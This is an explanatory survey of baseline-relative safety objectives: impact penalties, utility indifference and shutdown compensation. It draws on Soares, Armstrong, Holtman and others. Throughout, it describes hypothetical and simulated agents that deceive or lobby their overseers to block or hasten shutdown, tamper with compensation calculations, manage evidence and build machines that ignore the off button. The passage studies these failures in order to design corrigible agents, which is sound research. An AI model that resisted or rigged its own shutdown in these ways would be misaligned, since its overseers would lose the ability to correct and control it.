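# Choosing the reference point in baseline-relative safety objectives

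## What a reference point does in a safety objective

A baseline-relative safety objective scores an artificial agent by comparison with a reference point. The reference point may be the world as it stood when the agent started, what would have happened had the agent done nothing, or what the agent expected before someone pressed its off button. AI safety researchers developed such objectives because a designer can usually say what task an agent should do but cannot list everything it must not do along the way.

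*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room. A vase of water stands in the way, and the robot will probably knock it over. Its objective puts no value on anything except moving the box, so a tiny saving of time can outweigh a great deal of damage. The designer could penalise breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to find and penalise every such disruption in advance.

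The list also lengthens as agents grow more capable. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, describe a designer who forbids killing people, then imprisoning them, then reducing their happiness or sense of liberty, and still has not finished. They propose instead to limit how much the agent changes the world, whatever the changes are. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain that this might work because people have already arranged most environments to suit themselves, so a penalty on large changes is a rough substitute for a complete list. The agent is then penalized for breaking the vase, even though nobody listed it, because the vase is whole in the reference case.

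Shutdown raises a similar problem. An agent that can get more utility by running than by stopping has a reason to keep people from pressing its off button. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues doubt that penalties for deception or for blocking the button would solve this, because the agent would still have a reason to look for ways to influence people that the penalties don't cover. They examine another approach, which adjusts the agent's utility so that stopping is worth exactly as much as continuing. This adjustment also needs a reference point, which is the utility the agent could have expected if it had continued.

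### Agents, utilities and counterfactuals

An agent here is any system that chooses actions to score highly on an objective. The state is the condition of its environment at one time step. A policy is the agent's rule for turning what it has observed so far into an action, or into a probability for each action. Utility is the number an objective assigns to an outcome, and researchers usually call it reward when the objective assigns it step by step. Many objectives discount later rewards by multiplying a reward *k* steps away by γ*ᵏ*, where γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away is worth 8.1 now.

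Since outcomes are uncertain, the agent ranks its options by expected utility. It multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results, so a fair coin toss that has utility 10 on heads and 0 on tails has an expected utility of 5. Adding the same constant to the utility of every outcome doesn't change the agent's choices, but adding it to only some outcomes can, and the shutdown designs use this.

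A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened had something been different. Once a robot has crossed a room, we can't observe what would have happened if it had stayed put, so we have to calculate it from a model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* describes models that can do this. They give the truth or probability of counterfactual claims and predict the effects of interventions.

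Intervening on something differs from learning about it, and much in the later designs depends on the difference. Woodward (2007) uses the example of a barometer and a storm, both of which are affected by air pressure. Suppose that the pressure is low on 20 of 100 days, and that storms occur on 16 of those days and on 4 of the other 80. The barometer always follows the pressure. Someone who sees a low reading should expect a storm with probability 16/20, or 80 per cent. If they instead push the needle down themselves, they learn nothing about the pressure and should keep to the overall rate of 20 storms in 100 days, or 20 per cent. The first calculation is conditioning, written P(storm | low reading), and the second is an intervention, written P(storm | do(low reading)).

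An off button can resemble the needle. People tend to press it when they have seen something go wrong, so learning that nobody pressed it is evidence that things went well. Supposing that the button has jammed provides no such evidence. "How the agent would have done without a press" can refer to either case, and the two can give different numbers, so a designer who wants to use it as a reference point has to pick one.

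### Two general forms

In the first form, the agent loses reward for departing from a baseline, which is the name for the reference point of an impact measure. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent at every step

task reward − β × *d*(actual state, baseline state).

The deviation measure *d* expresses the gap between the two states as a number, and β sets how much that number weighs against the task. Krakovna and colleagues compare a robot that breaks a vase to save a few steps with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Both acts are irreversible, so a ban on irreversible acts would rule out the omelette. With a penalty of, say, 5 for either breakage, the robot would not break a vase for a shortcut worth 1 but would still break eggs for an omelette worth 50. Armstrong and Levinstein write the same form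 as *u* − μ*R* and cap the task utility *u* so that a very large success cannot justify a very large impact. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that the formula also presupposes a model that predicts the effects of the agent's actions.

The second form leaves the task utility alone until some event occurs, and then switches to another utility and adds a payment. In the model that Soares and colleagues use, the agent takes one action *a*, sees whether its programmers press the button, and takes one more action. U_N is the utility for normal operation, and U_S rewards shutting down. The agent maximises

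U_N, if nobody presses the button;

U_S + *C*, if somebody does.

The compensation *C* makes up the difference between the two cases:

*C* = E(U_N | no press; *a*) − E(U_S | press; *a*),

where E stands for expected utility. If the agent expects 10 from its task without a press and 2 from shutting down after one, *C* is 8, and the agent expects 10 either way. *C* depends on the first action but not on the last. Once the press has come, *C* is the same whatever the agent does next, and the agent simply does what U_S rewards.

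Three families of designs grew out of these ideas. Indifference methods use the second form to give the agent no reason to seek or avoid an event such as shutdown, through what *Human Control* (2023) calls a carefully tuned compensatory reward. Impact measures use the first form to discourage side effects. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes counterfactual oracles, question-answering systems that earn a score for accuracy only on the rare occasions when a random event hides the answer from every reader. This design is related to the second form, because the system receives a fixed reward of zero in the event that people read the answer.

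### Two ways to gain

Both general forms compare a quantity from the actual world with one from the reference case. An agent can raise its score by changing the actual world, as the designer intended. For example, the robot can walk round the vase or do its task better. The agent may also be able to raise its score by changing the reference point.

In impact measures, this could happen through the inputs to the baseline. Lindner and colleagues write the baseline as a function *b*(s₀, sₜ₋₁, *t*) of the starting state, the previous state and the time, with each design using some of these inputs. The agent can't influence the starting state or the time, but it partly determines the previous state. Suppose the baseline is the state that would have followed had the agent done nothing at the latest step, and *d* compares only the two states at that moment. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues,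 the agent puts a vase on a moving conveyor belt and waits. When the vase reaches the end and breaks, it would also have broken had the agent done nothing at that step. The actual state and the baseline therefore both contain a broken vase, so the penalty for the breakage is zero.

With compensation, the reference point is an expectation, and an agent can shift an expectation without improving anything. Soares and colleagues describe an agent whose task utility is 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, E(U_N | no press) is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the off button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so E(U_N | no press) rises to 10, and the compensation raises the agent's utility after tails to 10 as well. The gain comes from conditioning, because an unpressed button is now evidence of heads, though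 the arm doesn't make heads more likely. If the expectation were instead computed under an intervention, which supposes the button is jammed however the coin lands, it would be 5 with or without the arm.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls an event riggable if its expected probability depends on the agent's policy, and unriggable if every policy gives the same expectation after any history of observations and actions. In the coin example, the button press is riggable and the coin toss is not.

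Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from reward, has a comparable weakness. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) treats the reward as depending on both the state of the world and the settings of the reward function, which some physical system has to store. An agent can raise its reward by improving the state, but it can also do so by altering the settings, which is a failure known as wireheading. One remedy the paper describes is to have the agent predict the futures that different policies would bring and judge them all by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by altering the function later.

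### Four choices in every design

Designs differ most visibly in what they hold fixed. They can fix a belief, such as the agent's expectation of U_N, or a state, such as the agent's starting state. They can also fix a policy. For example, Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine a robot that hands out age wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks. Its reward depends on whether a customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identity card.

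The remaining option is a whole hypothetical world. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which the AI never turned on. To give that world a real probability, they suggest sending the switch-on signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, then conditioning on the blockage. They note that a counterfactual might work better if the designer cares about what the AI causes rather than what its presence indicates, but they use conditioning for simplicity. But a hypothetical world need not have any chance of occurring. In the oracle of *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), the events that hide the answer happen only in the model the system uses for planning.

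A designer must also decide when to fix the reference point: once at the start, afresh at every step, or at the moment of the event. In the coin example, the arm can affect *C* because *C* takes its value after the agent has chosen whether to build the arm. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), a study of robots that try to learn what a human wants, compares two ways of setting the reward for shutdown. One gives the robot what it expects to receive once it is already in the situation where someone presses the button. The other gives it what it would expect if it avoided shutdown. Under the first, the robot may still gain by avoiding the button. Timing also affects the kind of reasoning needed. Naiff and Goel observe that comparing with a past in which the agent never acted requires counterfactual reasoning, whereas comparing with a future in which it stops acting requires only causal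 prediction.

The reference case must also specify what the agent itself does. In many impact measures the agent takes a no-op, which Krakovna and colleagues define as an action with the same effect as turning the agent off for one time step. Lindner and colleagues note that this differs slightly from assuming the designers never deployed the agent, because a machine's mere presence can affect its surroundings. In methods that compensate an agent for shutdown, the reference case assumes that the agent carries on with its task. For an oracle, it assumes that the oracle answers as usual but nobody reads the answer.

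Finally, if a reference point has to be calculated, the designer must decide whose probabilities to use. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows the true probabilities, but insist that where its estimates differ from the truth, the calculation must use the estimates. To see why, suppose an agent expects 10 from carrying on, while its better-informed overseers expect only 7 and set the compensation to match. By its own estimate, the agent would lose 3 from a press, so it has a motive to prevent one. Armstrong and Levinstein also consider having the agent estimate what a reasoner without its limits would believe. If the agent's own beliefs determine the reference point, anything that changes those beliefs also changes the reference point. Naiff and Goel, who let the agent estimate its own impact, have to assume that it will not tamper with its model of the world to cheat itself.

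## Paying an agent so that shutdown costs it nothing

Giving a simple machine an off button is easy, but it becomes difficult when the machine can disable its own shutdown code, talk its programmers out of pressing the button, or build a second machine without one. Soares and colleagues call the task of designing an agent with no reason to do any of this the shutdown problem. They study it as a small model of correction in general, because switching a system off is the crudest way to correct it. They don't expect anyone to attach their button to a real agent.

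In their model, where the agent acts once before the programmers decide about the button and once after, the task utility U_N may contain mistakes. Soares and colleagues also admit that it is unrealistic to take the shutdown utility U_S for granted. An agent that is halfway through putting up a building, for example, could endanger people nearby if it simply let go of its heavy machinery. Even with U_S in hand, the programmers still have to combine it with U_N into one utility *U* that meets five conditions:

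1. If somebody presses the button, *U* gives the agent a reason to shut down.
2. *U* gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. *U* gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to get somebody else to press it.
4. The agent builds other agents, or new versions of itself, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

Soares and colleagues knew of no utility that meets all five.

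### Why a fixed reward fails

The simplest combination gives the agent U_N if nobody presses the button and a fixed reward *c* for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose an honest agent would earn 10 from its task and faces a 50 per cent chance of a press. It could also spend effort worth 1 on deceiving its programmers, which would cut the chance to 10 per cent. Its expected utilities are

honest: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × *c* = 5 + 0.5*c*;

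deceptive: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × *c* = 8.1 + 0.1*c*.

Deception pays whenever *c* is below 7.75. To see that such a threshold always exists, let *v* be the value of the task to an honest agent, χ the cost of deception, *p* the chance of a press if the agent is honest, and δ the amount by which deception lowers that chance. Deception gains the agent δ(*v* − χ − *c*), because with extra probability δ it collects the task value, less the cost, in place of *c*. It loses (1 − *p*)χ, because it also pays the cost in the cases where no press would have come anyway. The gain exceeds the loss if

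*c* < *v* − χ − (1 − *p*)χ/δ.

Soares and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that if the reward for shutting down is low enough, the agent will spend resources to prevent the button press. Theorem 2 covers the opposite case, where the reward is high enough that the agent will spend resources to cause the press. For example, if the agent can spend 1 to raise the chance of a press from 50 to 90 per cent, it expects 0.9 + 0.9*c*, which is more than it expects from honesty whenever *c* is above 10.25. An agent that can't reach the button might then do something harmful to alarm its programmers into pressing it.

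In this example a reward between 7.75 and 10.25 would be safe, but the range shrinks as the agent loses less by manipulating. If it loses 0.1 instead of 1, the range is only 9.775 to 10.025. The designer therefore has to set *c* very close to 10, the most that the agent can earn from its task. Soares and colleagues show that this works in their simplest model, but the designer may not know the figure when building the agent, and it may change later. An agent that wins the lottery has far more to lose by stopping, and one that suffers a setback may prefer to press its own shutdown button.

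Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, reproduced both failures in a simulated car factory. At each step the agent can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. A petrol car earns it 2 until people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 afterwards, while an electric car always earns 1. If the agent does not interfere, people press the button at the end of step 6. But it can instead build nine petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby people to press the button earlier or later.

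With these rewards, the agent lobbied to delay the button press whenever it had any influence. When each act of lobbying delayed the press by two steps, the agent lobbied just often enough that the press never came. Holtman then varied the reward for an electric car after the press. At 1.5 the agent still lobbied for delay, at 2 it didn't lobby, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press. People also couldn't wait to set this reward until they pressed the button, because the agent would then have a reason to lobby them about its size.

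### Armstrong's construction

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had already proposed a payment that adjusts to the agent's circumstances. The paper describes an AI whose motives its makers don't fully understand. They have wired it with explosives, and someone holds the detonator and watches for signs of betrayal. An AI that wanted to betray them would normally have to seize the detonator or the person first. If it didn't care whether the explosives went off, it would probably skip that step, because a plan without it is simpler and has fewer ways to fail, and the makers could then destroy it. They could try to create this indifference by making destruction worth as much to the AI as a successful betrayal, but they would need to know what betrayal is worth to it, which Armstrong's method doesn't require.

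Let *u* be the AI's original utility, and let X be a chance event whose result is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. The makers arrange that X = 1 will almost certainly set off the explosives. Armstrong sorts the possible worlds in which X takes place into groups, putting two worlds in the same group *E* if their histories are identical up to X. Each group has two parts: *E*₁, where X = 1, and *E*₀, where X = 0. U(*E*₁) is the utility that the AI would expect if it were certain to end up in *E*₁, and U(*E*₀) is the same for *E*₀. The new utility *v* is

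*v*(world) = *u*(world) + U(*E*₀) − U(*E*₁), if the world is in *E*₁;

*v*(world) = *u*(world), in every other case.

Suppose that in one group the worlds with X = 0 have an average utility of 10, and the two worlds with X = 1 are equally likely and have utilities of 1 and 3. The worlds with X = 1 average 2, so the construction adds 8 to each, raising them to 9 and 11. Their average is now also 10, and the AI still prefers the better of the two because both received the same amount. In another group, the AI may have won the lottery before X, so that the worlds with X = 0 average 50. If the worlds with X = 1 still average 2, the construction adds 48 to each. Winning the lottery therefore gives the AI no extra reason to avoid the explosion.

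Armstrong proves that an AI with utility *v* makes the same decisions before X whatever the value of *p*. Within each group its expected utility is

*p* × U(*E*₀) + (1 − *p*) × U(*E*₀) = U(*E*₀),

and *p* drops out. The AI will learn things before X that rule out some worlds. But all the worlds in a group share one history up to that point, so no earlier observation can rule out one of them and leave another. The AI can only discard whole groups, and the two parts of every remaining group stay equal.

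Armstrong wanted X to be something like a quantum measurement, partly to keep *p* constant. If X were uncertain only because the AI lacked information, the AI might work out the result in advance. If it concluded that X = 0 was impossible, it would have to calculate U(*E*₀) by dividing a total utility of zero by a probability of zero. A quantum measurement avoids this problem, and Armstrong thought that a coin toss in a chaotic environment might too. Such an event is also unriggable, since nothing the AI does can change its odds. By contrast, if people decide whether to press a button after watching the AI, its behavior can change the odds that they press it.

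Somebody also has to sort the worlds into groups. Armstrong expected the AI to be much better at this than people, but thought it could be dangerous to leave the job to an AI that was also improving itself and its view of the world. Armstrong offered a partial safeguard by proving that the balance still holds when any of the groups are combined. Overseers with only a crude version of the AI's utility could therefore check that the worlds with X = 1 and X = 0 still had the same average utility.

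### From a random event to a button

Soares and colleagues apply the same idea to the button by adding a compensation *C* to the shutdown utility, equal to the expected task utility minus the expected shutdown utility. An action *a* then has the same expected utility, E(U_N | no press; *a*), whether or not the button is pressed. The agent therefore won't give up any task utility to change the chance of a press. In the earlier example, honesty is now worth 10 and deception 9, however likely the press. Before the button's state is known, the agent behaves exactly like one that pursues U_N and believes that nobody will press the button. Such an agent can still engage in news management, as in the coin and arm examples, but not in the kind of manipulation that a fixed reward encourages.

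Suppose Bob is walking to Tower Bridge in London, and when he arrives he will receive £1 for every minute left before midnight. Alice carries a radio transmitter with a button. If anyone presses it, Bob has to go to St Paul's Cathedral instead. A device then calculates how long each walk would take from where he is and adjusts his reward to cancel the difference. If someone presses the button at 11 p.m., when Bob is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 minutes from the cathedral, he earns £30 at the cathedral instead of £40 at the bridge, and the device adds £10. Bob has no reason to steal the transmitter or plead with Alice, since he gets £40 either way.

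Bob has no reason to prepare for the press either. Suppose a slightly longer route would have left him, at 11 p.m., 21 minutes from the bridge but only 10 minutes from the cathedral. After a press he would earn £50 at the cathedral, and the device would deduct £11 because his walk was 11 minutes shorter. That leaves £39, the same as he would get on that route without a press. The detour costs him £1 in both cases, even though it would bring him to the cathedral 20 minutes sooner if Alice pressed the button. Bob will therefore take the direct route even if he is nearly certain that she will press it, and he would refuse even a one-second detour for the same reason.

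Armstrong's *Indifference and compensatory rewards* (2017) extends the compensatory reward to any change in an agent's reward or policy. When people change the reward from R₀ to R₁ and the policy from π₀ to π₁, they give the agent V(R₀ | π₀) − V(R₁ | π₁), where V is the agent's own estimate of its expected reward. Some learning agents, such as Q-learners, need no compensation because they value a situation by the best action available in it, whatever action they take. *Utility indifference*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, explains that people can therefore make a Q-learner output zeros for a few rounds without teaching it that the situation was bad. The article adds that this depends on the Q-learner being unable to represent the possibility of interruption, which a more general intelligence probably could.

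Holtman's factory agent is a harder test because it can foresee the button press perfectly. Holtman had the agent calculate the compensation from the state of the factory at the moment of the press, as Bob's device does. The agent then stopped lobbying at every level of influence tested, even where one act of lobbying would have moved the press by five steps.

The formula of Soares and colleagues did worse in the same factory because it ran into the division by zero that Armstrong had warned about. Just before the button press, the agent knew it was coming, so its expected utility given no press was undefined. Holtman's simulator set this value to zero, and the agent went back to lobbying for delay. Holtman's own formula starts from the actual state and calculates what an agent with the task reward could still achieve from there, so it doesn't condition on an event that the agent knows to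 be impossible.

But the agent could still tamper with this calculation. The compensation subtracts what an agent with only the shutdown reward could earn from the same state. In one version of the factory, the agent could build a device that reads the reward function stored in its computer and sabotages electric-car production if it finds only the shutdown reward. The real agent stores a combined function, so the device goes off only in the hypothetical factory, where it lowers the amount subtracted and so raises the compensation. In simulation, the agent built the device and then, in most runs, lobbied for the shutdown button to be pressed earlier so that it could collect the compensation sooner. Holtman's remedy is to have the hypothetical agent store the same combined function as the real one but act on only part of it, so that the device would not go off in either factory.

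### The cost of not preparing

Bob's refusal to make a detour is harmless, but the same reasoning can lead an agent to make the off switch useless. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that with machines that obey the shutdown button, the agent would earn 10 from its task, or 2 from shutting down after a press. Machines that ignore the button are slightly easier to program and would let it earn 10.01 from its task, but they would keep running after a press, which U_S would score at −1,000. The compensation for a press is 8 with the obedient machines and 1,010.01 with the others. The agent therefore expects 10 with the obedient machines and 10.01 with the others, whether or not the button is pressed, so it builds machines that ignore the button.

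Soares and colleagues prove in Theorem 6 that, in general, the agent prefers the action with the higher task value, however small its advantage and however much worse it is for shutdown. The agent therefore fails the fourth condition. Arbital attributes this to subtracting U_S in the compensation, which compensates the agent for any damage it does to its own shutdown, and draws the lesson "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function."

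A designer could tell the agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour no matter what, but Soares and colleagues point out that it might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. They conclude that the fourth and fifth conditions are in tension. An agent that acts exactly like a U_N maximiser until the shutdown button is pressed can't also use any resources to stay ready for shutdown.

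*Human Control* lists what must be true for the compensated agent to be safe regardless. Among other things, the agent must still be able to obey a shutdown request after whatever it did earlier, and the human must still ask for shutdown when it is needed. In the paper's example of the second assumption failing, an operator is equally likely to want the agent shut down or left running, and will ask for what they want if left alone. The agent can manipulate the operator into sometimes not asking for shutdown when they want it. Manipulation raises the agent's task reward when no request comes, so the agent manipulates the operator and then obeys whatever they ask. On average, the operator does worse than if the agent had shut down. Compensation removes the agent's reason to care whether it is asked to shut down, but the task itself can still give it a reason to manipulate.

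The paper also considers a proposal called causal indifference, in which the agent maximises

E(U_N | do(no request)) + E(U_S | do(request)).

The agent plans for both cases but treats their weights as fixed, so it has no reason to influence the request and some reason to prepare for it. On the building site, obedient machines now score 10 + 2 and the others 10.01 − 1,000, so the agent builds the obedient ones. But it still fails in the operator example, because manipulation scores higher when the agent supposes that no request comes.

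Holtman replies to Soares and colleagues that part of the trouble comes from their model, which places the agent's utility outside the world. Nothing can alter it there, so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman instead stores the reward function inside the simulated world, along with everything else that the agent can change. The agent then uses its current function to judge any successor. A successor with different goals would usually score worse, so the agent prefers to pass on the function intact, including the part that takes effect after the shutdown button is pressed.

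That preference has limits, though. When offered free petrol cars in exchange for deleting its compensation, the simulated agent refused four but accepted six, and its successor went back to lobbying. An agent that keeps its reward function can also still neglect the equipment that shutdown requires. Holtman added a process that would destroy the factory's ability to make electric cars at step 10, which the agent could prevent at step 3 by building one car fewer. An agent without compensation prevented it, because it expected to need electric cars after the button press. The compensated agent didn't, and after the factory lost that ability, it could build nothing that people still wanted. In another run, the compensated agent interrupted production at step 6 to build a faster petrol line, but the button was pressed before it had used the line.

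Holtman's repair subtracts 10,000 from the task reward at every step where an agent pursuing the shutdown reward could expect to earn less than 5. The penalty also applies in the hypothetical continuation, so the agent can't escape it by hastening or delaying the button press. With the penalty, the agent gave up the car and kept its equipment. It had been indifferent between two equally expensive sub-agents for running a second petrol line, but now chose the one that obeyed a stop signal. The designer must again choose numbers in advance, but the numbers only have to secure a minimum rather than strike an exact balance.

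The penalty protects only what the shutdown reward measures. That reward counts finished cars, so the agent would incur no penalty if a sub-agent went on making petrol engines for ever. Holtman relies on the expectation that capable agents will usually want to keep control of whatever they build, in case their plans change. This is plausible for an agent that is unsure of its future goals, but weaker assurance than Holtman's proofs about the agent's own behaviour before and after the press.

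Small side effects on production can also override the agent's indifference to the button. Holtman let the agent press or disable the button and varied how this affected car production. If either act reduced a step's production by 1 per cent, the agent left the button alone. If neither act affected production, it had no preference, and if either act raised production by 1 per cent, the agent took it. Holtman therefore recommends designing the button so that tampering with it takes a lot of resources. In one design, a remote centre keeps sending messages, signed with a secret key, that permit the agent to continue, and the agent treats a lack of messages as a button press. To disable this button, it would have to break the encryption or raid the centre.

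### A conflict with sensible bets

The unpreparedness is hard to separate from indifference. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that any agent that always satisfies two modest-looking requirements has circular preferences. The first, "weak indifference", requires the agent to prefer action A to action B if A has higher expected utility both given that an event such as shutdown happens and given that it doesn't. An agent that broke this rule would sometimes give something up to change the chance of the event. The second, "sane pure bets", requires the agent to prefer the action with higher expected utility when two actions leave the event equally likely.

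In the proof, Northland and Southland are at war, and exactly one of them will win. An agent that is supposed to be indifferent to the winner can bet on either country, and it chooses which country a courier will take the bet to. The courier is such an eloquent pacifist that the country he visits will probably surrender. He charges 0.1 for carrying a bet against the country he visits.

| Courier goes to | Bet on | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected utility |
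|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.8 |

Suppose the agent plans to send the courier to Northland with a bet on Northland. Betting on Southland instead leaves the odds of the war unchanged and raises expected utility from 0.1 to 0.8, so sane pure bets requires the switch. Sending this new bet to Southland would save the fee, which is better by 0.1 whoever wins. Weak indifference therefore requires it, although it makes the bet very likely to lose. With the courier going to Southland, sane pure bets requires the agent to bet on Northland instead. Weak indifference then requires it to send that bet to Northland to save the fee, which was the original plan. A similar example exists for any utility that isn't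 the same for all outcomes.

The agent proposed by Soares and colleagues avoids the circularity, but it accepts terrible bets. Suppose its task is to maximise the number of paperclips a year from now, and somebody offers it a sealed bet that will create one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroy a million if somebody does. The bet doesn't affect whether the button is pressed. If the chance of a press is 99 per cent, the agent should expect to lose about 990,000 paperclips. But it evaluates its actions as if the button will not be pressed, so it counts the bet as a gain of one paperclip and accepts. Bob refuses his detour for the same reason.

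The proof doesn't rule out a safe agent, but any safe design has to break at least one of the two requirements. Its author suggests looking for designs that break them in clear and limited ways. A reader who replied to the proof thought sane pure bets was the one to give up, and gave the example of an AI that uses medicine to make people more intelligent. It could run careful studies and show people the results, or release a virus that raises intelligence quickly and also makes everyone love the AI. Both options carry almost no chance of shutdown, and the virus brings the benefits sooner. An agent that satisfies sane pure bets would therefore choose the virus, which is the opposite of what we would want from an agent that accepts correction.

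Another reader objected to indifference itself and argued that an agent should want to shut down when its users want it to. A third pointed out that if such an agent would also rather keep running, it has a reason to influence what its users want. It could do so by being helpful or by letting them believe it is helpful.

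## How the timing of the payment leads to self-pausing and news management

Compensation is meant to leave an agent with nothing to gain or lose from a button press. Whether it succeeds depends on when the compensation is calculated and what information the calculation uses. The following example is invented.

A delivery robot sets out without knowing the road conditions. During the morning it receives traffic news, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Its task is worth 14 after good news and 6 after bad news, so the task's expected value at the start is 10. The operators then press the robot's off button with probability 0.2, regardless of the news. The robot can force or block a press, but doing either reduces its payoff by 0.5. Shutdown itself is worth 0, so after a press the robot's payoff is its compensation minus any loss from interfering.

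### Three times to calculate the payment

Suppose the designers fix the compensation at the start, at 10. After bad news, the robot's options are worth

leaving the button alone: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.8;

forcing a press: 10 − 0.5 = 9.5.

It presses its own button, because the payment is now worth more than the task. This is self-pausing. After good news the payment is worth less than the task, and the options are

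leaving the button alone: 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 10 = 13.2;

blocking a press: 14 − 0.5 = 13.5.

So the robot blocks the button. The payment was exactly right when the designers set it, but the news changed the value of the task. Depending on the news, the robot now has one or the other of the two motives that Soares and colleagues derived for a fixed reward in Theorems 1 and 2. A higher cost of interfering would help, but the two motives differ in strength. Forcing a press gains the robot 3.2 before costs, because it would otherwise have had an 80 per cent chance of carrying on with a poor task. Blocking a press gains only 0.8, because a press was unlikely anyway.

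The formula of Soares and colleagues doesn't fix the payment in advance. It takes the expected task utility given no press and subtracts the expected shutdown utility given a press, and both depend on what the agent does before it learns anything about the button or the news. Suppose the robot has two options at that stage. It can simply wait, or it can set up a device that will press the button if the news is bad. If it waits, a press is equally likely after either kind of news, so an unpressed button says nothing about the traffic:

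P(good news | no press) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.5.

The expected task value given no press is then 10. With the device, the button never stays unpressed after bad news:

P(good news | no press) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0) = 1.

The expected task value given no press is now 14. Under this formula the agent expects that same amount whether or not a press comes, so the robot expects 10 from waiting and 14 from the device. The device operates half the time at a cost of 0.5, which leaves 13.75. (This treats the cost as separate from the utilities in the formula. If the cost counted towards U_S, the subtraction would refund it and the robot would expect the full 14.)

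The device doesn't improve the traffic, and it reduces the value of the deliveries. A robot that waits works 80 per cent of the time and completes deliveries worth 8 on average. With the device, it works only when the news is good and the operators don't press the button, so its deliveries are worth 5.6 on average. The robot's score still rises because it has arranged for bad news and button presses to coincide, which is news management. Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good a sign they are. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news".

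The same incentive can also make an agent resist shutdown. If the delivery robot can't press its own button but can arrange to block presses after good news, the expected task value given no press rises from 10 to 10.44. After subtracting the value lost in arranging this, the robot still expects 10.19, which is more than it gets from waiting. Soares and colleagues describe an agent whose programmers would try to shut it down if they heard something that is very good news under the agent's flawed U_N. That agent has an incentive to change the programmers.

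The probability of the good outcome makes no difference. Suppose the robot could exchange its route for a gamble worth 100 with a probability of 1 per cent and nothing otherwise. The gamble is worth 1 on average. But if a device presses the button after every loss, the expected task value given no press is 100, so the robot would take the gamble.

Holtman reproduced this kind of behaviour in the simulated car factory. At one step, the agent could build a button-pressing arm without penalty and then gamble on that step's production. If it won, it made 20 cars instead of 10. If it lost, it made none and the arm pressed the button. Under the formula of Soares and colleagues, the agent gambled at every probability of winning Holtman tried, from 30 to 70 per cent. An agent without compensation gambled only at 70 per cent, because losing would also have made the button press happen sooner.

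The third option is to calculate the compensation when the button is pressed, using everything known by then. The delivery robot receives 6 for a press after bad news and 14 for a press after good news. It expects 6 or 14 if it leaves the button alone and 5.5 or 13.5 if it forces or blocks a press, so interfering always loses it 0.5. The device doesn't help the robot either, because a press after bad news gives it 6 however often the button is pressed.

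Before the news arrives, the robot's plans have these expected scores:

| Compensation | Leave the button alone | Press after bad news | Press after bad news, block after good news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the start | 10 | 11.35 | 11.5 |
| Expected task value given no press | 10 | 13.75 | 13.5 |
| Calculated at the press | 10 | 9.75 | 9.5 |

Holtman's own design calculates the compensation when the button is pressed. With this design, the agent's choice in the gambling test depended only on the odds. It refused at odds of 30 and 40 per cent, had no preference at 50, and gambled at 60 and 70. Whenever it gambled, it also built the arm, because the arm came with the gamble at no extra penalty. Holtman suggests offering the gamble separately and attaching a large penalty to the arm, so that the agent has a reason not to build it.

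Starting the calculation even one step too early can lead the agent to lobby for an earlier press. Holtman tried a version of the earlier formula that drops the conditions "no press" and "press" but still starts from the step before the press. The agent behaved well when it had little influence over the button, but lobbied for an earlier press when it had more. In a step spent lobbying, it built nine petrol cars, which the task reward values at 2 each and the shutdown reward at −2. The formula evaluated that step under both rewards and added the difference of 36 to the compensation. Because the agent discounts later rewards, this bonus was worth more to it the sooner it came. Starting from the state of the factory at the press removes the bonus, because by then the agent has already built the cars.

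### Supposing the button is set from outside

Soares and colleagues suspected that counterfactual reasoning might cure news management, and left the details for later. One correction, which came out of online discussion of their paper, gives the agent

U_N + E(U_S | do(press)), if nobody presses the button;

U_S + E(U_N | do(no press)), if somebody does.

The agent receives the utility of what happened, plus the utility it would have expected if something outside the situation had set the button the other way. This stops the delivery robot from inflating its payment, because supposing that something outside the situation set the button to "not pressed" provides no evidence about the traffic. E(U_N | do(no press)) is therefore 10 with or without the device.

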